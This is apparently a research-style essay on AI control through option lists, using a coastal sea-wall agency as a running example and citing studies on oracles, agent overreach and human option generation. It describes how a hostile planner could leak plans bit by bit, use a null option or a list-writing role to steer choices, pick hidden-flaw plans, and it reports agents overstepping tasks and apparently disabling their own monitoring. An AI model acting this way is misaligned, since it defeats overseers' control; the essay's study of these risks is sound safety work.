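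The approach has other drawbacks. The rules of *Contest* allowed one run of the oracle per episode, generally ruled out using other oracles on the same problem, and required people to estimate the outcome by the end of the episode. Armstrong reminded entrants that every question had to include an automated way of checking the answer. People can't discuss the question with the oracle to clarify what they mean, although such discussions are often how an adviser discovers that a client has asked the wrong thing.

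### Are yes-or-no questions safe enough?

The shortest useful list of answers has two entries, yes and no. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe an oracle that answers a single question with one of these as the most extreme form of their design, and consider it highly unlikely that either answer would free the oracle.

The argument that such an oracle could still be dangerous is that, with repeated use, its yes-or-no answers can convey any plan, because computers store all text and programs as strings of ones and zeros. At eight answers per character, a page of 3,000 characters takes 24,000 answers. One commenter on *how to safely use an optimizer* wondered whether an AI could conquer the world with "one awkwardly delivered kilobyte or less", and answered "Maybe." A kilobyte is about 8,000 yes-or-no answers, or roughly 2,400 choices from a list of ten.

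This argument proves that limiting each answer doesn't limit the total output. It doesn't prove that ordinary use would produce a dangerous text, because the people asking the questions decide what each answer means. An official who asks whether to restore the marsh will not read the reply as the next digit of a computer program. Somebody would have to request the text piece by piece, which a careless or malicious user might do. Short answers therefore protect people only if someone also controls which questions users may ask and how many.

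An AI can also convey information by not answering. The commenter who raised the kilobyte was discussing an AI that could choose whether to answer, which is another yes-or-no choice. A planner with a null option has the same choice. If the agency responds to "none of these" by adding entries or relaxing its standards, the planner has influenced the list it chooses from.

Fischer warns about this with random filters. If the AI returns nothing, people may loosen the filter and try again, which would be very dangerous if the AI was holding back an acceptable answer until the filter was loose enough. Fischer suggests comparing several AIs to catch this, but acknowledges that the comparison would fail if every sufficiently capable system followed the same strategy. An agency could also decide beforehand what it will do when the planner chooses the null option, so that the planner gains nothing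 by choosing it strategically.

### One hostile choice between two ordinary options

The limits on repeated use don't help if a single choice can do great harm. Gwern, another commenter on Fischer's post, argued that it can. Two common, respectable options may have different advantages, while one has a weakness that few people think about. An AI with hostile aims could choose that option every time. Reviewers would find good reasons for the choice, and the reasons might all be true.

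Another commenter in the thread replied that the choice in Gwern's example was an important one, whereas Fischer's random filter leaves the AI to choose between randomly selected answers. Fischer agreed. If a random filter removes nearly all the possible answers, the two that remain are unlikely to differ in the particular way a hostile AI cares about. Making them differ in that way would take far more than one bit of selection.

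This defence works well for a random filter but less well for a written option list. People write lists for decisions that matter, and they try to include options that differ in important ways. The agency has therefore already given the AI an important choice, so the AI doesn't have to arrange one.

Part of the reply still applies. The AI's choice can cause a disaster that people didn't foresee only if one of the options has a serious consequence that its authors missed and the AI knows about. If the engineers understand their eight plans thoroughly, a hostile planner can pick the worst one but can't surprise anyone. So the danger grows with the gap between what the AI knows about the options and what the authors know. That gap may be small for a sea wall and large for a new drug or software.

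Carlsmith argues in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* that restricting what an advanced AI can do is difficult mainly because the AI might use strategies that people could not have thought of or could not recognize while it was carrying them out.

As a rough illustration, suppose that an agency writes a new list of ten plans every year for twenty years, and that each plan independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of a hidden, catastrophic flaw. Picking a plan at random each year would carry about a 2 per cent chance of choosing at least one flawed plan. A hostile AI that could recognize every flaw would have about an 18 per cent chance, because it would need only one flawed plan among the 200. An equally knowledgeable AI that shared the agency's goals would almost always avoid the flawed plans, so the AI's goals determine whether its knowledge makes the list much safer or much more dangerous.

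A hostile planner can do harm even when no plan has a hidden flaw, because it can choose the worst plan on the list. If the value of plans follows the normal distribution used earlier, the best of ten plans is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and the worst is 1.54 below it, so a hostile planner's choice would be about three standard deviations worse than a helpful one's. The agency would be better off picking a plan at random than using a planner it suspected of working against it.

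A hostile choice can also do harm by leaving a good option unused. A participant in the *Contest* discussion gave an extreme case where one of the listed actions would stop a dangerous AI from arising. An oracle that expected this AI to reward it would recommend something else, and disaster would follow even if every other action on the list were harmless.

Gwern had a broader concern that applies even if the AI isn't hostile. A plan can be dangerous because the people who wrote it left out a precaution, and in fields such as computer security, plans that omit something important far outnumber plans that don't. Fischer agreed that such omissions are a threat but thought people could deal with accidents and human attackers more easily than with a superintelligent opponent, so a method that removed the opponent would still be very useful. An option list gives only partial protection against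 such an opponent, because the AI can't write a trap into a plan but can still choose a plan that people made dangerous by accident. Reviewers therefore need to ask of each entry what would happen if someone who wished them harm chose it.

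## What if the AI also carries out the option it chose?

An option list limits what a planner can choose, but no written option specifies every action needed to carry it out. If the AI also carries out its choice, it makes all the decisions that the option's writers left open. It may search the possible ways to do so for the one that scores highest, and then the safety bound for short lists no longer applies.

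More detailed options leave the AI less room to search for its own way of carrying them out, but they take much longer to write, and an AI may not follow them. If people instead write a list of small permitted actions, each action is precise, but the AI can combine them in almost unlimited ways. Most of the evidence comes from AI agents that write and run software, so it applies only loosely to building sea walls.

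### One sea wall at three levels of detail

Suppose the planner picks the coastal agency's mixed plan, which restores the marsh, raises the weakest third of the wall and leaves the rest until 2045. The list could describe this option as a slogan ("Build the staged sea wall"), a ten-page plan or a full schedule of works. The table assumes the project involves 2,000 decisions with four reasonable answers each, so each decision left open adds two bits of freedom. All the figures are invented.

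| Form of the option | What it settles | Decisions left open | Freedom left | Work to write one | Work to write seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slogan | The general idea | 2,000 | 4,000 bits | Minutes | Under an hour |
| Ten-page plan | Route, height, budget, main materials, limits on side effects | 1,900 | 3,800 bits | 20 days | 140 days |
| Full schedule | Drawings, suppliers, dates, order of work | 50 | 100 bits | 2,000 days | 14,000 days |

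If the options are slogans, choosing one of eight takes only 3 bits of selection, and the AI would do more than a thousand times as much selection while carrying out the chosen slogan.

Digging new creeks through the marsh, for example, produces a lot of mud, and the slogan leaves open where to put it. An AI that still maximizes the agency's score could pile the mud along the edge of the simulated area, where it would act as an embankment and divert the storm surge to the neighbouring town. The AI would then have built an embankment that nobody listed as an option while carrying out a plan that everybody considered safe.

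The people writing a plan can settle the dangerous decisions first, so the ten-page plan can be much stricter than the slogan even though it leaves 95 per cent of the decisions open. They can also set general limits. For example, a rule that no work may raise flood levels outside the agency's area would forbid the mud heap even if nobody had thought of it, provided that somebody measures flood levels there.

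A full schedule leaves the AI little to exploit, but writing seven of them would take one engineer more than sixty years. A full schedule also copes poorly with surprises. If the ground turns out softer than the survey indicated, the AI has to either stop, which delays the work, or improvise, which revisits decisions the schedule had settled.

The agency could avoid most of the writing by having the planner choose among ten-page plans and asking engineers to write a schedule only for the chosen one. That would take 2,140 days instead of 14,000. But the plans it scored would be less precise, so the planner might pick one whose problems appear only in the drawings.

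### Precise entries, unlimited combinations

An AI agent acts through tools, which are programs that let it read a file, send a message or run a command. Developers often list the tools an agent may use. Each entry can be short and exact, but as with sequences of safe answers, developers can check every entry without checking what the agent can do by combining the tools. Twenty tools allow about ten trillion sequences of ten uses, even before counting the different inputs the agent can give each tool.

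A single entry can also be so broad that the rest of the list hardly matters. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask users before it runs a command, and users can list commands that it may always run. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule by June 2026. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent allowed anything that runs through a programming language such as Python. Allowing Python is nearly as broad as allowing any command, because a Python program can delete files, send data or start other programs. "Hire a contractor" would be a similar entry on the coastal agency's list.

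Claude Code's auto mode ignores rules that Anthropic knows to be this broad, but Anthropic concedes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that any list of such rules "will inevitably be incomplete".

Another approach is to limit the total damage. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) recommends layers of containment, such as an isolated computer, restricted network access and a spending cap, partly because actions can be "individually safe but collectively dangerous". These limits work whatever combination of actions the agent tries. They also reduce what it can achieve, and Huang and Zhou consider the central difficulty to be finding the tightest workable limits.

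### How agents fill the gaps in instructions

Anthropic keeps a log of its agents' mistakes, and several began with a vague request. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (side copies of a project's code). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI also found agents that had read routine instructions as permission for actions nobody intended.

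Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured how often this happens. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 routine tasks in running software systems, such as undoing a release. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified its object and how much damage a mistake could do. The correct action was the same in all 32 versions, and a program checked what the agent had changed.

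Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent crossed a boundary in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the runs in which it acted. It changed the wrong thing, did more than the task required, or both. Vague descriptions of the object caused most of the wrong choices. The agents were barely less likely to act when there were signs that a mistake would be serious.

Only one of the 32 versions was fully explicit, so these rates are weak evidence about carefully written requests. But a slogan on an option list is much like the vaguer versions.

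An agent can also overstep while doing the right task. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives the examples of reading bank records to help with a travel budget and phoning an airport when nobody asked for a call. Both could be useful, which makes them hard to recognize as overreach. An AI building the sea wall might read residents' insurance claims to improve its flood estimates.

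*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) observes that users rarely list what is off limits, so agents have to infer it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test for unrequested actions with 500 scenarios and roughly 7,500 runs. Claude Code took such actions in 0.0 per cent of cases when the instructions stated what it was authorized to do, and in 17.1 per cent when they did not.

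When people write options, a few sentences on what an option does not authorize may therefore be more useful than several pages of detail. The same result suggests that the agent relied on the sentence instead of working out the limits from the task. If so, an unwritten limit, such as one on where to put the mud, may have little effect.

### How developers narrow their agents

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM, each from a different team building a product around an AI agent. Each developer ranked five risks relevant to their product, explained the order, and then drew a "bow-tie" diagram of one risk their team had tried to reduce. The diagram showed the risk in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other, with the measures the team had taken against each cause and consequence.

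Many of these measures made the products less like agents. Fifteen developers limited how far the agent could adapt, for example by fixing its workflow, possible actions or response format. Eight restricted its tools or how it could use them, seven had users confirm or revise its actions, and five gave it easier problems. One developer never let its agent use a confidential sales database together with Google Search. That is a sensible rule for a known danger, but developers can't consider every combination as the number of tools grows, since twenty tools already form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

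Restricting the agents made them less flexible. One developer had replaced a fixed keyword search with an agent that wrote its own queries. The agent was more adaptable but less repeatable, and it now follows a predefined workflow. Another developer said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the product is. Twelve of the 35 described some trade-off between reducing risk and the agent's performance.

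Developers also doubted whether the limits would hold. Many had written their rules into the agent's instructions, which it can disobey. Seventeen worried that their safeguards were inconsistent, often because those safeguards were themselves language models.

Lee and colleagues studied one company and recruited people who already worked on these risks. The interviews show what developers do and what value they think is lost as a result, but don't measure that loss or the harm avoided.

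A broader survey, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), found similar practices. It collected data on 86 agents in use or on trial and examined 20 cases in depth. Of the surveyed agents, 68 per cent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. In 16 of the 20 cases, people had laid out the workflow in advance. One agent that prepares requests for insurance approval always looks up the coverage, reviews the medical need and identifies risks, in that order, but it completes each step by itself. That workflow is about as detailed as the ten-page plan.

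Those data are from April to November 2025, and practice has probably loosened since. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

### Do agents follow a detailed plan?

Writing a longer option helps only if the AI keeps to it. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) tested this in 21,120 attempts by agents to repair software. The standard plan, which nothing forced the agents to follow, was to find the faulty code, write a test that reproduces the fault, fix the fault and check the fix.

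Some models followed the plan closely and others skipped or reordered steps, but all of them repaired more faults with it than without it. Reminding them of the plan every five steps made them depart from it less and improved the results. Liu and colleagues scored obedience from 0 to 1 by combining how many of the plan's steps the agent took, whether it took them in order and whether it added others. An agent that found and fixed the fault but skipped both tests would score 0.63 by this formula, so agents could get a fairly high average score even if they skipped every safety check.

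Adding detail took time and could also hurt the results. A poor plan was worse than no plan, and even sensible steps added early on sometimes made the results worse, especially when they didn't suit the model's usual way of working. The models were small or fairly old by the end of 2026, so newer ones may follow plans better. But they would then also carry out any mistakes in the engineers' plans more faithfully.

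Software that blocks any action outside the schedule would make the schedule binding instead of advisory. But it could block only the actions it can check, and a payment is easier to check than the quality of concrete.

### Leaving the work to people

At several companies in Pan and colleagues' study, the agent gives advice and people act on it. At one, engineers carry out the agent's recommendations for fixing failures. At another, the agent can read the company's systems and write reports but can't change anything.

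Having people carry out the chosen option removes the AI's freedom in execution but gives up much of its speed. Pan and colleagues report developers' estimates that their agents outperform people about tenfold, even when the agents take minutes to respond. Losing that speed would matter little for the sea wall, since the building would take years and people would do most of it anyway, but it would matter far more for closing a storm barrier.

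Engineers and contractors can make mistakes or cut corners, but if they had to move the mud, they would probably ask where it should go and might notice the town next door. They also would not compare thousands of places to find the one with the highest score.

### Pausing for approval

One compromise is to let the AI carry out the option but have it ask for approval before each important action. But people soon stop reading the requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of requests to run a command, but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented.

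Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who didn't know what behaviour it was measuring. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so careful professionals might do better, but the decline should concern any agency that plans to review 1,900 decisions one by one.

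Pauses also slow the work. Teams and companies that let an automatic checker replace most of them submitted about 25 per cent more code changes, although these users may have differed in other ways. The checker blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. In a separate test on 52 real cases of agents overstepping, Anthropic's checker missed 17 per cent. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented, so a second AI can misread an instruction much as the first did.

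The agency would probably do better to review the whole plan and then pause only for a few decisions. Huang and Zhou describe a gate that blocks some actions outright, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by whether people can undo them and how much damage they could do. Someone has to classify the actions well, and they might easily mistake moving mud for a routine one.

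The AI can also decide for itself when to ask. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that an AI's possible actions should include asking, seeking confirmation and doing nothing. These actions would work like a null option during execution. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but cautioned that it may not stop at the right moments.

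### Giving the work to a weaker AI

The agency could let a strong planner choose the option and a weaker system carry it out, because the weaker system would be worse at finding harmful ways to raise the score. But according to Huang and Zhou, separating planning from execution takes longer on simple tasks. If the planner divides the work into too many pieces, coordinating them becomes a burden, and if it divides the work into too few, the pieces are too hard for the weaker system.

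A weaker system may also be worse at respecting limits. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) gave agents 30 security-testing tasks that they could complete only by breaking the written rules. Claude Opus 4.8 kept to the rules 35.6 percentage points more often than the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without the rules, Opus's success rate was only 10 points higher than Sonnet's. A comparison of two models can't establish a general pattern, and the two may differ in training as well as ability, but the agency shouldn't assume that a weaker AI will be more obedient. A hostile planner could also choose the option that it expects the weaker system to get wrong.

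The agency could get some of the benefit without using a weaker system by withholding the score from whichever AI does the work and asking it only to finish the plan within a budget and stated limits. The AI would then gain nothing by diverting the flood to the next town, but it might still pile the mud on the boundary if that were the cheapest place to leave it.

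## How good are the lists that people write, and what happens when AI helps?

People who list their options for an unfamiliar problem usually miss most of the good ones, and they think they have missed only a few. They do better when they work separately, pool their ideas and use their objectives to prompt more ideas. Language models can add many more options. But an AI planner that drafts its own list regains much of the influence that the list was meant to take away.

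Most of the evidence comes from students and managers who worked without AI. The experiments with language models cover lists of objectives and one-sentence answers to moral dilemmas, both of which are much simpler than plans for a coast.

### What students missed about parking

In the early 1980s, psychologists at the University of Oklahoma asked students how the university could ease its parking shortage. The students had unlimited time, and the researchers encouraged them to write down every idea, good or bad. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) describes the experiments, which the group published in a journal in 1987.

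The researchers pooled the answers, merged minor variations, and had other people rate how useful each action would be. The best action scored 100. On average, a student listed 11.2 actions, but only 4.4 had a positive rating and about 2.5 scored above 45, near the middle of the range. The pooled list contained 25 actions that scored above 45.

About 63 per cent of the students suggested a multi-storey car park, which the student newspaper was discussing at the time. Only about 7 per cent suggested the top-rated action, improving the trolley and transit services.

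The group then repeated the experiment, this time paying some of the students. Some could earn up to a dollar for each good action, and others earned 50 cents for every action. Those paid for quantity did somewhat better than the rest, but students still typically found only two or three good actions. When the researchers asked how many good ones they had missed, the typical answer was about three. Gettys compares the problem to high blood pressure, which patients don't notice. People judge what is missing by searching their memories, the same search that failed to find the missing actions.

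The comparison is a little unfair to the students, since no individual should be expected to match a group. An agency that can carry out only one plan also needs one excellent option rather than 25 good ones, and most students thought of the car park, which scored 77.5.

### Gaps that readers don't notice

A reviewer may not notice what is missing from the list either. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches. They found that people were quite insensitive to what the diagrams left out.

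One of their diagrams showed reasons why a car might not start. People who saw the full version put the chance of "all other problems" at about 8 per cent and gave three of the main branches a combined 39 per cent. Another group saw the diagram without those three branches, so it should have put "all other problems" at about 47 per cent, but its average answer was 14 per cent. An official who reads a coastal list without any buyouts could easily make the same mistake and conclude that the list is nearly complete.

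People also overlook their own aims. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) found that people omitted nearly half of the objectives they later recognized as relevant to their decision, and that the omitted objectives were almost as important to them as the ones they had listed. This affects which options people think of, because engineers who forget that residents value the beach have less reason to think of restoring the marsh.

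In *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, Siebert and Keeney (2015) found that people facing important personal decisions identified fewer than half of their options when the full set wasn't obvious. The options they missed were as good on average as the ones they found.

Missing half of the available plans may do less harm than it seems. Suppose the agency lists ten of the twenty plans it could have found. Under the normal distribution used earlier, the best of the ten is on average only about a third of a standard deviation worse than the best of the twenty. The loss would be much larger if the missing plans included a few outstanding ones.

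Organizations often don't write a list at all. In *Surprising but true*, Nutt (1999) examined 356 decisions in medium-sized and large organizations in the United States and Canada. Half failed, and Nutt names a limited search for alternatives as one cause. According to *Rethinking out of the box*, from the business school IMD, Nutt's research showed that decision-makers considered only one option in seven out of ten cases. More than half of those decisions failed, compared with less than a third of those with two or more options.

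These figures don't prove that a second option would have prevented the failures, because managers who consider only one option may also be in a hurry or forcing through a favourite project. Ohio State University's *Effective decision making tactics* explains that Nutt interviewed two executives about each decision, and counted it as completely successful if the organization adopted it and was still using it two years later. Under that definition, a sea wall built to the wrong height could easily count as a complete success.

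### When the first idea is good

Other research makes long lists look less necessary. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders and found that they rarely compared options. They recognized a fire as a familiar type, thought of one response, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead unless they foresaw a problem. Klein and colleagues later found that the first moves chess players thought of were much better than moves picked at random.

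In *Take the First* (2003), Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab showed handball players film of an attack, froze the picture and asked what the player with the ball could do. The options that came to mind first were better on average than later ones, and players who thought of more options tended to make worse final choices.

Firefighters, chess players and handball players face similar situations again and again, and they soon learn whether they chose well. But a coastal agency may replace its sea wall once in a generation, so its engineers have had little chance to develop reliable first ideas about that decision. Their first ideas about smaller matters, such as repairing a pump, may be reliable.

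A handball player with five ideas also has to compare them in a moment, whereas an AI planner can compare a hundred plans without difficulty, so a long list wouldn't harm the planner's choice in the same way. It could still do harm, because each added entry may be a bad plan that scores well. If people's later ideas are also worse on average, a team has a further reason to stop before it has written down everything it can think of.

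### Who writes a good list?

Knowing a subject well may not be enough to write a good list of options. In *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, Engelmann and Gettys (1983) first asked 12 psychology graduate students how their own department could keep attracting talented students, a problem the participants knew from experience. They produced an average of 26 distinct actions each, ranging from 11 to 63.

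To test whether expertise explained this, the researchers gave the same students a problem they had no special knowledge of. In it, a Canadian student in Oklahoma had run out of money and immigration rules barred them from taking a regular job. The 12 graduate students came up with 213 ideas, and the 12 undergraduates came up with 127. The graduate students covered an average of 8.0 main courses of action, compared with 4.9 for the undergraduates.

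Engelmann and Gettys credit divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas. On a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the typical graduate student scored 56 and the typical undergraduate 30. The groups were very small and differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive. The graduate students weren't much better at judging what they had missed, typically estimating that they had left out four reasonable actions.

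Siebert's *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?* (2016) found that experience does improve the quality of people's options. The two results are compatible if experience helps people think of better plans more than it helps them think of different kinds of plan. An agency would then want a team that includes both people who know the coast and people who are good at producing unusual ideas.

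In four of their studies, Siebert and Keeney found that people came up with more and better options when shown their own objectives as prompts. In a later study, Siebert found that the prompts helped people whatever their experience. For the coastal town, the objective "keep the beach" might lead someone to suggest bringing in sand, and "don't borrow more than the town can repay" might lead them to suggest building the wall in stages.

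Asking more people also helps, but it takes a lot of them to find a rare idea. If each person has a 7 per cent chance of thinking of the best action, as in the parking problem, the chance that at least one of ten people does so is

$$1 - 0.93^{10} \approx 0.52.$$

It takes 32 people to raise the chance above 90 per cent. The calculation assumes that people think independently, which is less likely if they talk to each other. In a related task, where people suggested explanations for some facts, Gettys's group found that four people in discussion did only as well as 1.8 people working separately.

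Gettys recommends choosing good divergent thinkers, training them to analyse the problem and having them work separately, though the group had not tried all three measures together. Giving people more time did little, as students who returned to the parking problem after a week mostly added small variations on their earlier ideas.

### Choosing from an unfinished list

Textbook decision theory assumes that somebody has already fixed the options. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in *Decision Making Under Great Uncertainty* (1996), treats not knowing the options as a distinct kind of uncertainty. Someone with an unfinished list can choose from it as if it were complete, wait, postpone the decision while searching for more options, or choose provisionally and keep searching. Each approach has drawbacks. For example, if the coastal agency spends three years looking for a better plan,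 the town has to rely on the old wall during that time.

Richard Bradley and Mareile Drechsler use the similar term "option uncertainty" for a different problem in *Types of Uncertainty* (2014). People know that an option is available but not exactly what it would lead to, even if they know everything else about the world. For example, the result of "Build a movable barrier" under a medium rise depends on which barrier somebody builds.

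Bradley and Drechsler argue that treating problems like these two as ordinary uncertainty about facts makes the uncertainty about the world more severe. In the barrier example, the agency would have to count every possible design as a separate state of the world, and it would need probabilities for thousands of designs that nobody has described.

One way to handle missing options is to add "keep looking" to the list and score it like any other entry. Its score depends on how likely the agency is to find a better plan, and how much better that plan would be. People seem to be bad at judging this. The Oklahoma students thought they had missed about three good actions when they had missed more than twenty, so people like them would stop searching too early. They would also score the null option too low, since part of its value is that the agency then goes back and writes a better list.

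Comparing lists is probably a better way to estimate how many plans are missing than asking people what they missed. Suppose one team writes eight plans and another separately writes ten, with four plans on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's plans, which suggests that it found about half of all the plans there are, so the total is about twenty. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate is probably too low, because obvious plans such as the car park turn up on every list and increase the overlap.

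### Steering the choice with an entry nobody picks

Whoever writes the list can influence the result without changing the planner, the simulation or the other entries. For example, if the list contains the wall (A), the marsh (B) and the mixed plan (C) from the coastal agency's table, someone could add strategy E, which sells the marsh for a marina and builds no defences. Its net benefit is 100 under a low rise, 20 under a medium rise, 0 under a high rise and −10 under an extreme rise.

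The agency chooses the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. Strategy E does badly by this rule, but adding it raises the best possible result under a low rise from 70 to 100. The mixed plan earns 60 under a low rise, so its regret there goes up from 10 to 40. The marsh earns 70, so its regret there is now 30, which is still less than its regret of 35 under a high rise.

| Strategies on the list | Largest regret of A | Largest regret of B | Largest regret of C | Largest regret of E | Choice |
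|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 30 | 35 | – | – | A |
| A, B, C | 40 | 35 | 10 | – | C |
| A, B, C, E | 60 | 35 | 40 | 80 | B |

Adding the marina changes the choice from the mixed plan to the marsh, even though the marina ranks last. Leaving out the mixed plan changes the choice to the wall. Three people using the same simulation and rule could therefore get three different strategies by writing different lists.

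The added entry doesn't need careful tuning. With E's other figures unchanged, adding it shifts the agency's choice from C to B if E's benefit under a low rise is between 95 and 150. Below that range the agency still chooses C, and above it the agency chooses E. A firm that restores marshes could gain from proposing a marina it doesn't intend to build, and an engineer could cause the same shift by accident.

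A fixed threshold removes this effect. At the earlier threshold of 50, the marina passes in only one future, so the agency still chooses the mixed plan, which passes in all four. Maximizing expected value also scores each entry separately, so an entry that loses can't change the order of the others. But with the odds assumed earlier, the marina's expected value is 73.5, higher than the marsh's 65.25, so the agency would get a marina and no sea defences.

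The agency can check for this kind of steering by removing each losing plan in turn and repeating the choice. If the winner changes, people should look at why the removed plan was on the list. This check can't reveal a plan that somebody left out, and no rule can choose a plan that isn't listed. People were poor at noticing the missing branches in the fault trees, so leaving out a rival plan may be the easiest way to steer a decision.

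### Options written by language models

An AI could fill some of these gaps, and models already write options that people like. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two options to each of 307 moral dilemmas that originally had two. One new option was a compromise, and the other changed the terms of the problem, for example by bringing in someone the original options had ignored. People with graduate training wrote the new options for 164 dilemmas. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143, and the researchers removed unsuitable ones.

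Five people judged each dilemma, and in about 60 per cent of cases their most popular answer was one of the added options. So the original pairs often lacked the option that people liked best.

People chose human-written and GPT-5-written additions about equally often, picking one in 60 per cent of the dilemmas with human-written additions and 62 per cent of those with GPT-5's. The 15 language models in the study chose the human-written additions 41 per cent of the time and GPT-5's 82 per cent.

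Choi and colleagues point out that the two sets covered different dilemmas, which may explain part of the gap. However, people judged the same two sets and showed no such preference. The gap was 45 percentage points for GPT-5 and about 41 for the other models, so a model favouring its own work can't be the main reason. The models may all prefer a certain style of writing.

If an AI planner prefers entries written by AI, it might rarely choose the human ones from a mixed list, even when people consider them just as good. The list would look like a joint effort but work almost like one written by AI alone. The agency could test for this by having one person rewrite all the entries in the same style and checking whether the planner's choice changes.

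Choi and colleagues also compared people and models on the same dilemmas. Judges compared options from two sources at a time and picked the better one. Human-written compromises won 29 per cent of their comparisons, while GPT-5's won 58 per cent. Among options that reframed the problem, people's won 24 per cent and GPT-5's won 68 per cent. People did much better on feasibility, where their reframed options won 43 per cent and GPT-5's won 44 per cent. The options were short texts of about 25 words, and nobody carried them out, so the results can't show whether the models' ideas would have worked.

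### Objectives written by language models

AI can also help at an earlier step by suggesting the objectives that people then use as prompts. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert (2025) asked GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, for objectives in six decisions that experts had already analysed, such as how to evacuate large buildings. They rated each set of objectives from 1 to 7 on nine qualities, and people who had written the original analyses checked the ratings.

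Most of the objectives made sense individually, with typical ratings of 5 for being measurable and 6.25 for being easy to understand. The lists as a whole were poor, with typical ratings of 2.75 for completeness and 2 for conciseness. The model usually listed 20 objectives, and many overlapped because they were only ways of achieving others on the list. Its list for evacuations left out the risk to rescue workers.

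Ralph Keeney, who wrote the original study of evacuations, thought the model's two lists were "better than most individuals could create" but shouldn't be used as they were. Both judgements may be right, since people forget many of their own objectives.

Overlap between objectives would matter if the agency turned them into a score. If the list included "reduce flood damage", "reduce repair costs" and "reduce insurance claims", the score would count much of the same damage three times, and the planner would favour walls too strongly.

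Telling GPT-4o Mini what makes a good set of objectives hardly helped. Giving it both suggestions on how to think of objectives and an expert's criticism of its first draft worked much better and produced sets of only six objectives. Simon and Siebert note that this criticism takes training in decision analysis, so a layperson couldn't easily provide it. GPT-4o Mini is far behind the models of late 2026, which would probably do better on the first attempt.

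### Do suggestions narrow what people think of?

Simon and Siebert advise people to write their own objectives before looking at the AI's, so that the AI's list doesn't anchor them. They didn't test this advice, but experiments on creative work support it. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers rated these writers' stories more highly, but the stories were more similar to each other. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch (2025) found that people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced a less varied pool of ideas than people who worked without it.

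That similarity is a particular problem for option lists, which need variety. If 32 engineers each ask the same model for ideas, their answers are no longer independent, so all 32 could miss the same rare plan and leave it off the pooled list.

An AI might reduce the problem by suggesting general strategies instead of specific plans. Gettys found that students who received a general strategy could usually think of ways to apply it, while those who received one specific example rarely worked out the strategy behind it and so didn't find related actions. An AI that suggests "move what is at risk" may therefore help the coastal engineers more than one that gives them a finished plan to buy out Harbour Street, and the engineers would still be writing the plans themselves.

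A conversation with an AI can also affect what people want. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants considered a decision between personal advancement and a commitment to someone close. Some discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and others read a fixed text of considerations that the same models had written. The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. Engineers planning a sea wall are in a different position, but the result is a reason for them to settle their objectives before talking to a model.

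### When the planner drafts its own list

How much protection is lost depends on what the AI does. The loss is greatest when the planner writes the entries, because it can then search an enormous number of plans before anyone sees the list. Narrowing a million candidates to ten can take about 178 bits of selection, while choosing one of those ten takes only 3.3 bits, so limiting the final choice would leave nearly all of the optimization in place.

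In the earlier example, where one plan in a thousand was bad, a list of ten plans from ordinary engineers had about a 1 per cent chance of containing a bad one. A million candidates would include about a thousand bad plans, all scoring higher than any honest plan, so a list of the planner's ten highest-scoring candidates would contain only bad plans.

People could review the ten entries and reject the ones that look dangerous, but they would miss many faults if they relied on the same simulation as the planner. This is because the planner's search favours plans whose faults don't lower their score. A planner with its own aims could also draft ten harmless plans and leave out the one it didn't want people to choose.

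A separate model that never sees the score would be safer, because it isn't searching for high-scoring plans. In that respect its drafts are more like an engineer's. The agency would still have to estimate how often those drafts contain a catastrophic flaw, and it has much less experience with them than with engineers' plans. If five human entries each have a one-in-1,000 chance of such a flaw, they add at most 0.5 percentage points to the chance that the list contains one. Five AI entries with a one-in-50 chance each would add up to 10 percentage points, and the planner might well choose one of them.

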